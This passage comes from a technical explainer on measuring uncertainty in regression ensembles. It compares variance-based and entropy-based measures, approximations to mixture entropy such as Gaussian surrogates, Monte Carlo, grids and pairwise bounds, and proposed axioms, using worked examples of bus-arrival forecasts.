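Spread grows tenfold, but the entropy measures are practically unchanged because there are still two windows, each as narrow as before. The expected pairwise KL divergence is unbounded and grows a hundredfold, in proportion to the squared distance.

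Near the ceiling, mutual information depends on how the members group together. Kolchinsky and Tracey analyze the case where members of the same group are nearly identical and different groups hardly overlap. The mutual information is then approximately −Σ w log w, where w is the share of members in each group. For five members, a four-to-one split gives 0.50 nats, a three-to-two split gives 0.67, and five separate predictions give 1.61, which is log 5. These values are the same whether the groups are ten minutes or ten hours apart.

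The mutual information of a ten-member ensemble can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. This limit grows with ensemble size, so values from ensembles of different sizes aren't directly comparable once the members' predictions have separated. Within one ensemble, mutual information can be nearly the same for a fairly unfamiliar input and a very unfamiliar one, because it levels off near the limit if the predicted means keep moving apart while the predicted variances stay small.

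### Changing the units

Measuring the bus's delay in seconds instead of minutes multiplies every value by 60 and divides every density by 60. Entropy is the average of −log density, so it rises by log 60, about 4.09 nats. The mixture entropies of A, B and C become 5.85, 5.77 and 3.90 nats. In general, multiplying the target by c adds log |c| to its entropy, and adding a constant to the target does not change it. Malinin and colleagues give the rule for targets with several dimensions.

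The same constant appears in both the mixture entropy and the mean member entropy, so it cancels from the mutual information. It also cancels from the ratio inside every Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the pairwise measure does not change. Spread, however, increases by a factor of 60, and total variance by a factor of 3,600.

A change of units doesn't affect a ranking, because it applies to every input alike. The choice of measure matters when the scale varies from one input to another. Malinin and colleagues raise this for networks that estimate distances from photographs, where one image may show a desk and another a long corridor. Suppose two ensemble members predict distances of 1.0 and 1.1 metres for a nearby wall, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. For a distant wall they predict 10 and 11 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The spread is ten times as large for the distant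 wall, but the mutual information is 0.34 nats for both, because in each case the means are two standard deviations apart. Spread is the better guide if an error of half a metre matters equally at any distance. If errors matter in proportion to the distance, or to the noise, mutual information avoids ranking every distant object as more uncertain.

Many regression models predict the logarithm of a target such as a house price, and ranking houses by mixture entropy can give a different order for log prices than for prices. For any smooth one-to-one transformation g, the entropy of g(Y) is the entropy of Y plus the average of log |g′(Y)|. Converting log prices back to prices therefore adds the mean log price, so a house ten times as expensive as another gains 2.30 nats more. Mutual information is the same for both, because it is the mixture's entropy minus the members' average entropy. The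 conversion adds the same amount to each term, since the mixture is the average of the members.

### Negative entropy

Bülte and colleagues regard negative values as a major drawback of entropy for regression. They argue that zero uncertainty should mean complete knowledge, so negative uncertainty has no natural interpretation. Adding a fixed constant cannot solve this, because the entropy of a Gaussian falls without limit as its variance approaches zero. The total can also be smaller than one of its parts, as in C, where the total is −0.19 nats and the epistemic part is 0.69 nats.

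The sign of a differential entropy has little meaning because it depends on the unit. A uniform distribution one unit wide has zero entropy. C's mixture entropy is negative in minutes, because its probability occupies the equivalent of less than one minute, but positive in seconds. Changing the unit does not change the order of the inputs, so selective prediction and the detection of shifted inputs give the same results. Differences between entropies also stay the same, and a difference of 0.69 nats corresponds to a factor of two in width.

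Differential entropy can be negative and depends on the target's units, which is a bigger problem when the size of the uncertainty matters. A passenger can't use a forecast of −0.19 nats, and saying that one prediction has twice the entropy of another is meaningless because the ratio changes with the units. Exponentiating the entropy h solves both problems. The value e^h is always positive, has the same units as the target, and equals the width of the uniform distribution with the same entropy. For a Gaussian it is σ√(2πe), so dividing by √(2πe), about 4.13, gives the standard deviation. For any other distribution, the same division gives the standard deviation of the Gaussian with the same entropy.

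Exponentiating also turns the sum of the mean member entropy and the mutual information into a product. After the rescaling, the first factor is the geometric mean of the members' standard deviations. The second is between 1 and the number of members, M, and works as an effective number of distinct members.

| Ensemble | Geometric mean of members' standard deviations | Effective number of members | Rescaled exponentiated entropy | Square root of total variance |
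|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.46 |
| C | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 3.00 |

The total can no longer be smaller than the aleatoric part, because the factor is at least 1. The values in the fourth column never exceed those in the fifth, since a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance. The two values are nearly equal for A, whose mixture is close to a Gaussian.

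For C, the rescaled value is 0.2 minutes, although the two forecasts are six minutes apart. Exponentiation fixes the sign and the units, but the result still doesn't reflect the distance between the forecasts. The geometric mean also gives a narrow member a lot of influence, even if that member is overconfident. If B's first member had a standard deviation of 0.05, the total variance would fall only from 2.125 to about 2.0, but the rescaled exponentiated entropy would fall by more than half, from 1.29 to at most 0.63.

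### Formulas for evidential regression

An evidential network outputs a distribution over Gaussians, which is in effect an ensemble with infinitely many members. *Evidential Deep Learning* (Schreck, Gagne and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual version, which outputs γ, υ, α and β for each target. The variance σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution with shape α and scale β. Given σ², the mean μ follows a Gaussian with mean γ and variance σ²/υ. Averaging over all these Gaussians gives a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Both families of measures therefore have exact formulas.

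In the table, Γ is the gamma function and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of log Γ. The variance formulas require α > 1.

| Uncertainty | Variance-based | Entropy-based |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | β / (α − 1) | ½ [log(2πe) + log β − ψ(α)] |
| Epistemic | β / (υ(α − 1)) | log Γ(α) − log Γ(α + ½) + (α + ½)[ψ(α + ½) − ψ(α)] + ½ψ(α) − ½ + ½ log(1 + 1/υ) |
| Total | β(1 + υ) / (υ(α − 1)) | sum of the two entries above |

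The entropy-based epistemic formula is the exact mutual information. It is the one-dimensional case of a result that Malinin and colleagues derived, rewritten in the evidential notation. Bülte and colleagues give a shorter expression,

½ [1/υ − log(α − 1) + ψ(α)],

which is the average divergence from the possible Gaussians to a single Gaussian with mean γ and variance β/(α − 1). Since that Gaussian is not the Student t distribution, the identity for a general reference q shows that this value is always larger than the mutual information. The expected pairwise KL divergence is larger again in the example below, where its formula, [1 + (2α − 1)/υ] / (2(α − 1)), also leaves out β.

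With α = 3 and υ = 2, the mutual information is 0.29 nats, the shorter expression gives 0.36, and the expected pairwise KL divergence is 0.875. The next table shows how the main measures change when β rises from 4 to 16.

| Measure | β = 4 | β = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric, variance-based | 2 | 8 |
| Epistemic, variance-based | 1 | 4 |
| Aleatoric, entropy-based | 1.65 | 2.34 |
| Epistemic, entropy-based (mutual information) | 0.29 | 0.29 |

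When a change of units multiplies the target by c, it multiplies β by c² and leaves α and υ unchanged. Mutual information is the same in every unit, so it cannot depend on β. It depends mainly on υ, which Schreck and colleagues describe as a virtual observation count. As α grows and the variance becomes nearly certain, mutual information approaches ½ log(1 + 1/υ). It grows without limit as υ approaches zero, which is possible because the number of possible Gaussians is infinite.

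The variance-based epistemic term is the aleatoric term divided by υ. If the network outputs the same α and υ for a rush-hour bus and a late-evening bus but a larger β for the first, the variance-based measure assigns more epistemic uncertainty to the rush-hour bus. This is reasonable when uncertainty is expressed in minutes, since the average of a noisier quantity is harder to estimate from the same number of observations. Mutual information is the same for both buses, because it measures uncertainty about the model relative to the noise. It would also fail to detect an unfamiliar input if only β increased.

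Schreck and colleagues predict three properties of the air near the ground from weather measurements: friction velocity, which is a speed, and the fluxes of sensible and latent heat. The variance-based epistemic values for friction velocity and the fluxes are in different units, so comparing them requires choosing a scale. The mutual information is in nats for all three.

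## Computing the entropy of an ensemble

Each Gaussian member's entropy has an exact formula, but the mixture entropy does not. In a single Gaussian, the logarithm undoes the exponential in the density and leaves a quadratic, whose average depends only on the variance. The mixture's density is a sum of exponentials, and the logarithm of a sum does not split into simpler terms:

mixture entropy = −∫ p̄(y) log[ (1/M) Σₘ N(y; μₘ, σₘ²) ] dy.

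This integral generally has no closed form because of the logarithm, so practitioners approximate it. Fishkov and colleagues also use an entropy based on the squared density, −∫ p̄². It has a closed form because squaring the mixture gives products of two Gaussians, each of which integrates exactly. But it is a different measure and can't replace differential entropy.

Classification avoids this problem. Berry and Meger (2023) point out in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators* that averaging class probabilities gives another list of class probabilities, whose entropy is a finite sum.

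Because the mean member entropy is exact, any error in the mixture entropy causes an equal error in the mutual information. An error of 0.1 nats is about 6% of A's mixture entropy but 30% of its mutual information.

### Replacing the mixture with one Gaussian

The quickest method replaces the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and total variance. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) merges an ensemble's outputs this way before splitting the variance into its two parts. Computing this Gaussian requires only the M pairs of means and variances and a few operations per member.

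The surrogate's entropy is ½ log(2πe × total variance). The mean member entropy can be written in the same form, as ½ log(2πe × geometric mean of the member variances), because averaging logarithms gives the logarithm of the geometric mean. Subtracting one from the other gives

surrogate mutual information = ½ log( total variance / geometric mean of the member variances ).

The surrogate gives 0.35 nats for A, 0.38 for B and 3.40 for C, while the exact values are about 0.34, 0.25 and 0.69. It is nearly right for A, about 50% too high for B and about five times the exact value for C. It also ranks B above A, although A has the higher entropy.

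The error is always in the same direction. Write g for the surrogate's density. Its logarithm is a quadratic in y, so its average depends only on the mean and variance of y, which are the same under the mixture as under g. The average of −log g(y) under the mixture is therefore the surrogate's own entropy. Subtracting the mixture entropy leaves

surrogate entropy − mixture entropy = ∫ p̄(y) log( p̄(y)/g(y) ) dy = KL(p̄ ‖ g),

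which is never negative. The same argument proves that a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance. The surrogate's error is small when the mixture looks like a Gaussian and grows as the mixture separates into peaks. For two members with equal variances, it depends only on the distance between their means.

| Distance between means, in standard deviations | Exact mutual information | Surrogate |
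|---|---|---|
| 2 (as in A) | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 1.15 |
| 60 (as in C) | 0.69 | 3.40 |

The exact value levels off at log 2, but the surrogate keeps rising with the logarithm of the distance. A published mutual information above log M therefore suggests that someone used the surrogate or another upper bound. Some users may prefer a measure that keeps rising on very unfamiliar inputs, but this behaviour comes from the approximation.

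The surrogate entropy is also an increasing function of the total variance alone. It therefore ranks inputs exactly as total variance does, and an experiment comparing the two will produce identical rejection curves and AUROCs. The surrogate mutual information carries separate information because it measures the spread relative to the members' noise. When all members have variance σ² and the spread is s, it equals ½ log(1 + s²/σ²).

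### Sampling from the mixture

Monte Carlo sampling estimates the integral by repeatedly picking a member at random, drawing a value y from its Gaussian and computing −log p̄(y). The average over K draws is an unbiased estimate of the mixture entropy and requires K × M density evaluations per input.

The error is proportional to 1/√K. For A, −log p̄(y) has a standard deviation of about 0.61 nats across draws, so the typical error is 0.06 nats with 100 draws and 0.02 with 1,000. The mutual information of A exceeds that of B by only 0.08 nats, so 100 draws are too few to rank the two reliably. If the members almost agree, the estimated mutual information can even be slightly negative.

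Noise is a bigger problem when the model predicts many numbers at once. For a Gaussian in d dimensions, −log p(y) has a standard deviation of √(d/2). That is 0.71 nats for one dimension and 11.3 for 257, the largest output size that Berry and Meger tested. With 1,000 draws, the typical error at 257 dimensions is about 0.36 nats, while the mutual information of a five-member ensemble cannot exceed 1.61 nats.

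Mutual information is the average of log( pₘ(y)/p̄(y) ), where m is the member that produced y. Averaging this log ratio directly often removes much of the noise, because unusual draws make both densities small. For C, almost every draw gives log 2, so a single draw is enough. For A, the standard deviation falls only from 0.61 to 0.56.

### Integrating on a grid

When the target is a single number, a grid of target values gives a better entropy estimate than random draws for the same amount of computation. Werner and Schmidt-Thieme (2025), in *Bayesian Active Learning by Distribution Disagreement*, used a grid for networks with Monte Carlo dropout. They rescaled the targets to lie between 0 and 1 and placed 200 points across that range. For each input, they computed the density from each run of the network at every point and averaged across runs to get p̄. They then estimated the entropy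 by integrating −p̄ log p̄ with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines.

This takes 200 × M density evaluations per input and has no random error. A fixed grid can still go wrong in two ways. First, a confident prediction may be narrower than the gap between points. Suppose the recorded delays run from 5 minutes early to 55 minutes late, so 200 points are 0.3 minutes apart. C's members have standard deviations of 0.1 minutes, so their peaks can fall between points. Depending on where the points lie, the estimated mixture entropy ranges from about −0.7 to 0.3 nats, while the exact value is −0.19.

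The other risk is that a grid limited to the range of the training targets misses part of the distribution, since predictions for unfamiliar inputs can extend beyond that range. In their main method, Werner and Schmidt-Thieme do not rescale the averaged densities to make up for missing area. Rescaling would not recover the shape of the missing part anyway.

Choosing a new grid for each input avoids both problems. It can run from five standard deviations below the lowest member to five above the highest, with points no further apart than the smallest predicted standard deviation. This gives the entropy of A and B correct to two decimals. C needs only about 70 points.

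The method is practical only for a small number of targets, because the number of points grows exponentially with the number of targets. With 200 points in each direction, two targets require 40,000 points and three require 8 million.

### Pairwise-distance estimators

With many targets, it is cheaper to avoid the integral and compare the members with each other. Kolchinsky and Tracey, whose bounds on the mixture entropy appeared above, derived a family of estimators that do this, and Berry and Meger applied them to regression ensembles. For equally weighted members, the estimate of mutual information is

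−(1/M) Σᵢ log[ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(−D(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ)) ],

where D is a measure of the distance between two members. Adding the mean member entropy gives the estimate of the mixture entropy.

The term exp(−D) is 1 for two identical members and close to 0 for two very different ones, so the expression in square brackets is roughly the share of the ensemble that agrees with member i. If three of five members agree and the other two agree only with each other, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the estimate is 0.67 nats, which is the entropy of a 0.6/0.4 split.

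The estimate is zero if D is always zero, and log M if D is infinite for every pair of different members. Two choices of D between these extremes give useful bounds.

Using the Kullback–Leibler divergence for D gives an upper bound on the mutual information. The proof uses the convexity of the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The average of a convex function is at least its value at the average, so averaging log pⱼ(y) over draws from member i before combining the members can only lower the average of log p̄(y). This average enters the entropy with a minus sign, so the estimated entropy can only rise.

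The Bhattacharyya distance, −log ∫ √(pᵢ pⱼ) dy, gives a lower bound instead. Between two Gaussians it equals

(μᵢ − μⱼ)² / ( 4(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) ) + ½ log( (σᵢ² + σⱼ²) / (2σᵢσⱼ) ).

For A this is 0.5, and exp(−0.5) is about 0.61. Each member's average over the pair, including itself, is (1 + 0.61)/2, or about 0.80, so the estimate is −log 0.80, or about 0.22 nats. The table compares both bounds with the other quantities.

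| Mutual information, in nats | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound (Bhattacharyya) | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Exact | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Upper bound (Kullback–Leibler) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian surrogate | 0.35 | 0.38 | 3.40 |
| Expected pairwise KL divergence | 1.00 | 1.76 | 900 |

The pairwise estimators are almost exact for C, where the surrogate is least accurate, but the surrogate is the most accurate approximation for A. Both pairwise bounds rank the three ensembles correctly. The upper bound can never exceed log M. It uses the same divergences as the expected pairwise KL divergence, but averages exp(−D) instead of D, which keeps very large divergences from dominating.

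The bias varies between ensembles, so the order may be wrong. For example, two members, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose means are 1.8 apart have a mutual information of 0.29 nats, which is more than B's 0.25, but their upper bound is 0.51, below B's 0.52. Computing both bounds shows how far a ranking can be trusted, because the order of two inputs is certain if the lower bound of one is above the upper bound of the other.

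Berry and Meger acknowledge the bias. They compared their estimates with Monte Carlo estimates in two one-dimensional simulations and report that the relative order of the inputs was preserved. Monte Carlo sampling did as well as the pairwise estimators at choosing training examples for an 11-dimensional simulated robot, but only with enough draws.

The gain in speed is clearer. Across outputs of 1 to 257 dimensions, the pairwise estimators were one to two orders of magnitude faster than sampling. In the published version, *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models with Pairwise Epistemic Estimators*, Berry and Meger (2025) report a speed-up of as much as 100 times. An ensemble of five members needs 20 Kullback–Leibler divergences per input, or 10 Bhattacharyya distances, which are the same in both directions. Sampling used at least 1,000 draws per input in the preprint's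 experiments. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of members, M, which matters little for five or ten members but would matter for hundreds of dropout runs.

Most of their tests used normalizing flows, networks that turn a simple distribution into a more flexible one through a reversible transformation. The ensemble members started from different Gaussians but shared the transformation. A shared reversible transformation does not change mutual information, so the Gaussian formulas gave bounds for non-Gaussian predictions.

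Werner and Schmidt-Thieme also proposed summing the divergences between consecutive dropout runs (first to second, second to third, and so on). This sum samples the terms of the expected pairwise KL divergence. It does not estimate the mixture entropy, so it needs a different name.

*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) gives a different bound for ensembles whose members each predict several peaks. Each member is a network that outputs a Gaussian mixture, so even the member entropies lack a closed form. The bound is a lower bound on the ensemble's entropy minus an upper bound on the mean member entropy, so it can't exceed the true mutual information. The lower bound on the ensemble's entropy uses the logarithm of the average density instead of the average logarithm, and the average density consists of the same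 pairwise Gaussian terms as the entropy of squared densities.

This lower bound never overestimates the mutual information, but it can underestimate it. If all members predict the same single Gaussian, the true mutual information is zero, but the bound gives −0.15 nats for each dimension of the target. It gives −0.04 for B, and 0.54 instead of 0.69 for C. A negative bound is uninformative because mutual information is never negative, and a higher bound for one input does not prove that it has more mutual information than another.

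### Working from samples alone

Some models produce random draws of the target but no density, so of the methods so far, only the surrogate works for them. Nearest-neighbour estimators also work, because they need only the distances between draws. If the k-th nearest neighbour of a draw is at distance r, then about k of the N draws lie in an interval of width 2r around it. The density there is roughly k/(2rN), and minus its logarithm is log(2rN/k). Averaging this over all draws, with a correction for the randomness of r, estimates the entropy.

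Pequignot, Yeganehparast and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Variational Inference*, give the formula for any dimension d:

entropy ≈ log N − ψ(k) + log V + (d/N) Σᵢ log rₖ(i).

Here rₖ(i) is the distance from draw i to its k-th nearest neighbour among the others, ψ is the digamma function, and V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions (V = 2 for a single target). The correction comes from replacing log k with the digamma term.

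They also use a matching estimator for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions. With N draws from the first and N′ from the second, it is

KL ≈ log( N′/(N − 1) ) + (d/N) Σᵢ log( sₖ(i)/rₖ(i) ),

where sₖ(i) is the distance from draw i of the first set to its k-th nearest neighbour in the second. For an ensemble, the first set can come from one member and the second from the mixture. Averaging the resulting divergences over the members estimates the mutual information.

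A small k reduces the bias because the density only has to be roughly constant over a shorter distance. But draws that nearly coincide give distances close to zero, whose logarithms are very large and negative. Pequignot and colleagues recommend a larger k in that case. Comparing every pair of draws takes about N² distance calculations, though sorting makes this much faster for a single target. The estimates are noisier than Monte Carlo estimates from the same number of draws because the method also has to infer the density. Guilhoto and colleagues mention another option, kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at each draw, but they warn that it may scale poorly with the number of dimensions.

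Which entropy the formula estimates depends on where the draws come from. Draws from the members' predictive distributions give the mixture entropy. Using only the members' predicted means gives the entropy of the distribution of those means, which leaves out the noise and falls towards minus infinity as the means converge. Five or ten means are also too few for a usable estimate.

### The entropy at the average parameters

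One shortcut averages the members' means and variances and takes the entropy of the single Gaussian with those parameters, ½ log(2πe σ̄²), where σ̄² is the average member variance. The formula is exact for that Gaussian, but it doesn't give the entropy of the ensemble. Unlike the surrogate, this Gaussian leaves out the spread variance.

In classification, averaging the parameters is correct because they are the class probabilities, so averaging them averages the distributions. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) computes total uncertainty this way. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) gives an example with a yes-or-no target, where total entropy is the same whether the probability of "yes" is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 or equally likely to be 0 or 1, because the average probability is one half in both cases.

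For Gaussians, averaging parameters and averaging distributions give different results. Averaging the distributions N(0, 1) and N(2, 1) gives a mixture with a variance of 2, while averaging their parameters gives N(1, 1), which has a variance of 1.

| Total entropy, in nats | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average parameters | 1.42 | 1.80 | −0.88 |
| Exact mixture entropy | 1.76 | 1.67 | −0.19 |
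| Gaussian surrogate | 1.77 | 1.80 | 2.52 |

The shortcut underestimates the ensemble's entropy for A and C and overestimates it for B. For A and C, its estimate equals the average member entropy, so subtracting the average member entropy from it gives an epistemic uncertainty of zero, however far apart the predicted means are.

The 2025 preprint by Bülte and colleagues treats this shortcut as the mixture entropy. It states that the total entropy equals the entropy at the average parameters, and that the epistemic part equals the average divergence from the members to the distribution with those parameters. The two statements conflict for a Gaussian ensemble. Averaging the exact formula for the divergence between Gaussians gives

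½ [ log σ̄² − (1/M) Σₘ log σₘ² + s²/σ̄² ],

which is larger than the difference between the two entropies by s²/(2σ̄²). It is 0.5 for A, 0.38 for B and 450 for C, and the identity for a general reference distribution shows that it is always at least as large as the mutual information.

The preprint's version of this formula also mistakenly subtracts the square of the average mean from the sum of the squared means instead of from their average. With this error, two identical members N(1, 1) would have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.25 nats instead of zero, and that value would change if the timetable moved by a minute.

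The shortcut's result also depends on which parameters are averaged. The preprint uses the natural parameters of a Gaussian, μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), in its general theory but averages means and variances in its ensemble example. For B, averaging the natural parameters gives a variance of 0.47 and an entropy of 1.04 nats, which is below the mean member entropy of 1.42 nats, so the epistemic part would be negative. Averaging the members' means and second moments, μₘ² + σₘ², gives the Gaussian surrogate.

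One of the preprint's theoretical results relies on the shortcut. Bülte and colleagues conclude that total entropy stays the same when the members' parameters move further apart without changing their average, because it depends only on the average parameters. But the exact mixture entropy can rise or fall. Starting from two members N(1, 1), moving the means to 0 and 2 gives A and raises the entropy from 1.42 to 1.76 nats. Starting from two members N(1, 2.125), changing the variances to 0.25 and 4 gives B and lowers the entropy from 1.80 to 1.67 nats, because the mixture has the same variance but is no longer Gaussian.

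These corrections concern the 2025 preprint. Bülte and colleagues published a revised version in 2026 with a more general parametric framework, so anyone using a formula from the study should name the version and check which entropy the formula contains.

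## When entropy and spread order inputs differently

Selective prediction and the detection of shifted inputs depend only on how a measure orders the inputs, so two measures with different formulas give the same results if one rises whenever the other does. Some entropy-based and variance-based measures are equivalent in this sense. The rest can order inputs differently when the ensemble members predict different amounts of noise, when their means are far apart, or when the noise varies between inputs.

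### When the orders must agree

Surrogate entropy is ½ log(2πe × total variance). Because the logarithm is strictly increasing, surrogate entropy and total variance order any set of inputs identically, regardless of how many members the ensemble has or how much they disagree.

In the benchmarks of Fishkov and colleagues, for example, surrogate entropy and total variance both had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.327 and an AUROC of 0.777 on shifted inputs. The two measures had different average ranks in active learning, 17.97 and 16.67, because the size of the values also affects which examples the method draws there. The difference is small compared with the reported standard deviations of 3.6 and 5.0.

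There is a second equivalence when each member predicts the same variance at every input. Write a for the average member variance and g for the geometric mean of the member variances. The surrogate mutual information is

½ log( (a + s²) / g ),

and only the spread s differs between inputs. The expression rises with s, so surrogate mutual information orders inputs exactly as spread does. So do total variance, which is a + s², and surrogate entropy. The members can differ from each other in their variances, as long as none of those variances depends on the input.

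Schweighofer and colleagues note that most regression models do not model the variance in their training objective, so constant noise is common. A network trained on squared error is equivalent to one that predicts a Gaussian with a fixed variance. After adding a fixed variance to each of the ten river-flow networks, ranking the days by surrogate entropy would therefore give the same order as ranking them by spread.

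A comparison of "entropy" with "standard deviation" is often a comparison of total with epistemic uncertainty. If the entropy comes from the surrogate and the standard deviation is the spread, the two orders are those of a + s² and s². The first of two inputs then has the larger spread but the lower surrogate entropy exactly when

a₂ − a₁ > s₁² − s₂² > 0.

A and B meet this condition. A's spread variance is higher by 1, but B's average member variance is higher by 1.125, so A ranks first by spread and B ranks first by surrogate entropy. B also ranks first by the square root of total variance, so the disagreement comes from including the noise, not from taking a logarithm.

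### Members that disagree about the noise

Suppose two members both predict N(1, 2.125), and we change their variances to 0.25 and 4, which gives B. The spread stays at 0 and the total variance at 2.125, although the members now disagree about the variance. Mutual information rises from 0 to 0.25 nats, but the mean member entropy falls by more, from 1.80 to 1.42 nats, because moving the variances apart around a fixed average lowers their average logarithm. The mixture entropy is the sum of these two quantities, so it falls as well.

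Whether a spread of zero is a fault depends on how the prediction is used. Both of B's members give the same expected arrival time, so their disagreement doesn't affect someone who only needs that. But it matters to someone who will miss a train if the bus is more than three minutes late, because the chance of that is about 0.003% under the first member and 16% under the second.

### Separated peaks

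Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026), in *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, point out that variance, which depends on distance, can fall as a distribution becomes flatter. Suppose a bus is equally likely to arrive at any moment in two one-minute windows, centred three minutes before and three minutes after the scheduled time. The variance is 9.08 and the entropy is 0.69 nats. Spreading the probability evenly over the seven minutes from the start of the first window to the end of the second lowers the variance to 4.08 and raises the entropy to 1.95 nats.

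Goring and colleagues argue that variance ranks such cases wrongly, because uncertainty should be higher when a distribution is closer to uniform. They are mainly concerned with predicting the most likely value, and the empty middle of a two-peaked distribution is a poor guess at that. If a forecaster predicts the mean and is scored by squared error, however, the variance equals the expected loss, so the two windows do have the higher expected loss.

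Separated peaks can also make the second equivalence fail if exact mutual information replaces the surrogate. With constant noise, exact mutual information still rises with the spread for two members, but it does not always do so for three. These two inputs show such a case, with each member having a standard deviation of 1.

| Predicted means | Spread | Exact mutual information | Surrogate mutual information |
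|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 and 20 | 9.43 | 0.64 | 2.25 |
| −6, 0 and 6 | 4.90 | 1.09 | 1.61 |

On the first input, two members make the same prediction and the third is 20 minutes away. On the second, all three predictions differ, but by less. Spread and the surrogate are higher for the first input because its third prediction is so far from the other two. Exact mutual information is close to its ceiling, so it depends mainly on the number of distinct predictions and is higher for the second input. One badly wrong network can therefore dominate the spread but has a limited effect on mutual information.

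### Noise that varies between inputs

Spread measures how much the ensemble members' means disagree, and mutual information measures that disagreement relative to the noise. When the members agree on a noise variance σ² and their means are close together, mutual information is approximately s²/(2σ²), where s is the spread. An input with twice the spread of another but four times the noise standard deviation has about a quarter of the mutual information. The next table compares predictions for two buses, using two ensemble members that agree about the noise for each bus.

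| | Rush-hour bus | Late-evening bus |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 4 and 8 | 0 and 2 |
| Standard deviation of each member | 4 | 1 |
| Spread | 2 | 1 |
| Mutual information | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Total variance | 20 | 2 |
| Mixture entropy | 2.92 | 1.76 |

Spread ranks the rush-hour bus as more uncertain, while mutual information ranks the late-evening bus higher. The two measures of total uncertainty agree because the noise dominates both.

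Each epistemic order suits a different purpose. One more record of the late-evening bus would reveal more about which member is right. But if the mean is treated as unknown, with a Gaussian distribution of variance s², one more record reduces that variance by s⁴/(s² + σ²). The reduction is 0.8 for the rush-hour bus and 0.5 for the late-evening bus, so a rush-hour record is better for reducing the squared error in minutes.

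Mutual information also depends on how much noise the members predict. Doubling both predicted variances in A leaves the spread at 1 but lowers the mutual information from 0.34 to 0.20 nats. If the ensemble predicts more noise for an unfamiliar input than for a familiar one, the unfamiliar input can have lower mutual information even when the members' means disagree equally on both.

### The three ensembles under every measure

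The table collects the values for A, B and C. Entropies and divergences are in nats.

| Type of uncertainty | Measure | A | B | C | Highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Total variance | 2.00 | 2.125 | 9.01 | C, B, A |
| Total | Surrogate entropy | 1.77 | 1.80 | 2.52 | C, B, A |
| Total | Mixture entropy | 1.76 | 1.67 | −0.19 | A, B, C |
| Aleatoric | Average member variance | 1.00 | 2.125 | 0.01 | B, A, C |
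| Aleatoric | Mean member entropy | 1.42 | 1.42 | −0.88 | A and B tied, C |
| Epistemic | Spread | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | C, A, B |
| Epistemic | Mutual information | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.69 | C, A, B |
| Epistemic | Surrogate mutual information | 0.35 | 0.38 | 3.40 | C, B, A |
| Epistemic | Expected pairwise KL divergence | 1.00 | 1.76 | 900 | C, B, A |

C is the most uncertain ensemble by spread and the least uncertain by mixture entropy. Replacing the mixture with a single Gaussian reverses the order of the total entropies. Among the epistemic measures, spread and exact mutual information give the same order, while the two other entropy-based measures rank B above A. The choice of approximation can therefore matter as much as the choice between variance and entropy.

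### Six axioms

Examples show that measures differ, but not which one is right. Bülte and colleagues address this with axioms, which are properties that a good measure should have. They represent uncertainty about the model as a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the parameters of the predictive distribution. An ensemble is a belief that gives each member's parameters a probability of 1/M. In words, the axioms are:

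- **Axiom 0:** Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are never negative.
- **Axiom 1:** Epistemic uncertainty is zero only when the belief is certain, with all its probability on one set of parameters.
- **Axiom 2:** Epistemic uncertainty is lowest for a certain belief and highest for one with infinite variance.
- **Axiom 3:** If the belief is certain, a predictive distribution with a larger variance has at least as much aleatoric uncertainty.
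- **Axiom 4:** Spreading out the parameters without changing their average raises epistemic and total uncertainty. A weak version only rules out a fall.
- **Axiom 5:** Shifting all parameters by the same amount leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged.

The results below come from the 2025 preprint, not from the version Bülte and colleagues published in 2026. They cover the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian, Poisson and gamma distributions.

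| Axiom | Variance-based measures | Entropy-based measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Met | Met by the epistemic part only |
| 1 | Not met | Met |
| 2 | Met if the mean is linear in a parameter | Lower bound met, upper bound not met |
| 3 | Met | Met if variance and entropy rise and fall together |
| 4 | Strict version not met | Strict version not met by the total |
| 5 | Met if the mean is linear in a parameter | Not met |

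Entropy fails axiom 0 because differential entropy can be negative. The preprint's example is an exponential distribution with a rate of 2e, whose entropy is −0.69 nats.

Variance fails axioms 1 and 4 for the same reason that B has no spread: epistemic variance measures only uncertainty about the mean. Bülte and colleagues consider a Gaussian with a known mean and an unknown variance. The epistemic variance is zero however uncertain the Gaussian's variance is, and it stays zero when the possible values of that variance are spread further apart.

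For axiom 2, they consider an exponential distribution with an unknown rate. A belief about the rate with infinite variance (a Pareto distribution) has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.37 nats, while one with finite variance (an inverse-gamma distribution) has 0.52 nats. These values are average divergences to the distribution with the average rate rather than to the mixture, so they are not exact mutual information, but exact mutual information can break the axiom too. For example, a belief about a Gaussian's mean can have infinite variance and still put almost all its probability very close to one value, so that an observation reveals almost nothing about the mean. The upper bound matters little for ensembles, because a finite number of members always has finite variance.

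The conclusion about entropy and axiom 4 applies to the preprint's shortcut, the entropy at the average parameters, which automatically satisfies the weak version of the axiom. The exact mixture entropy violates even the weak version, because it falls when two N(1, 2.125) members change into B.

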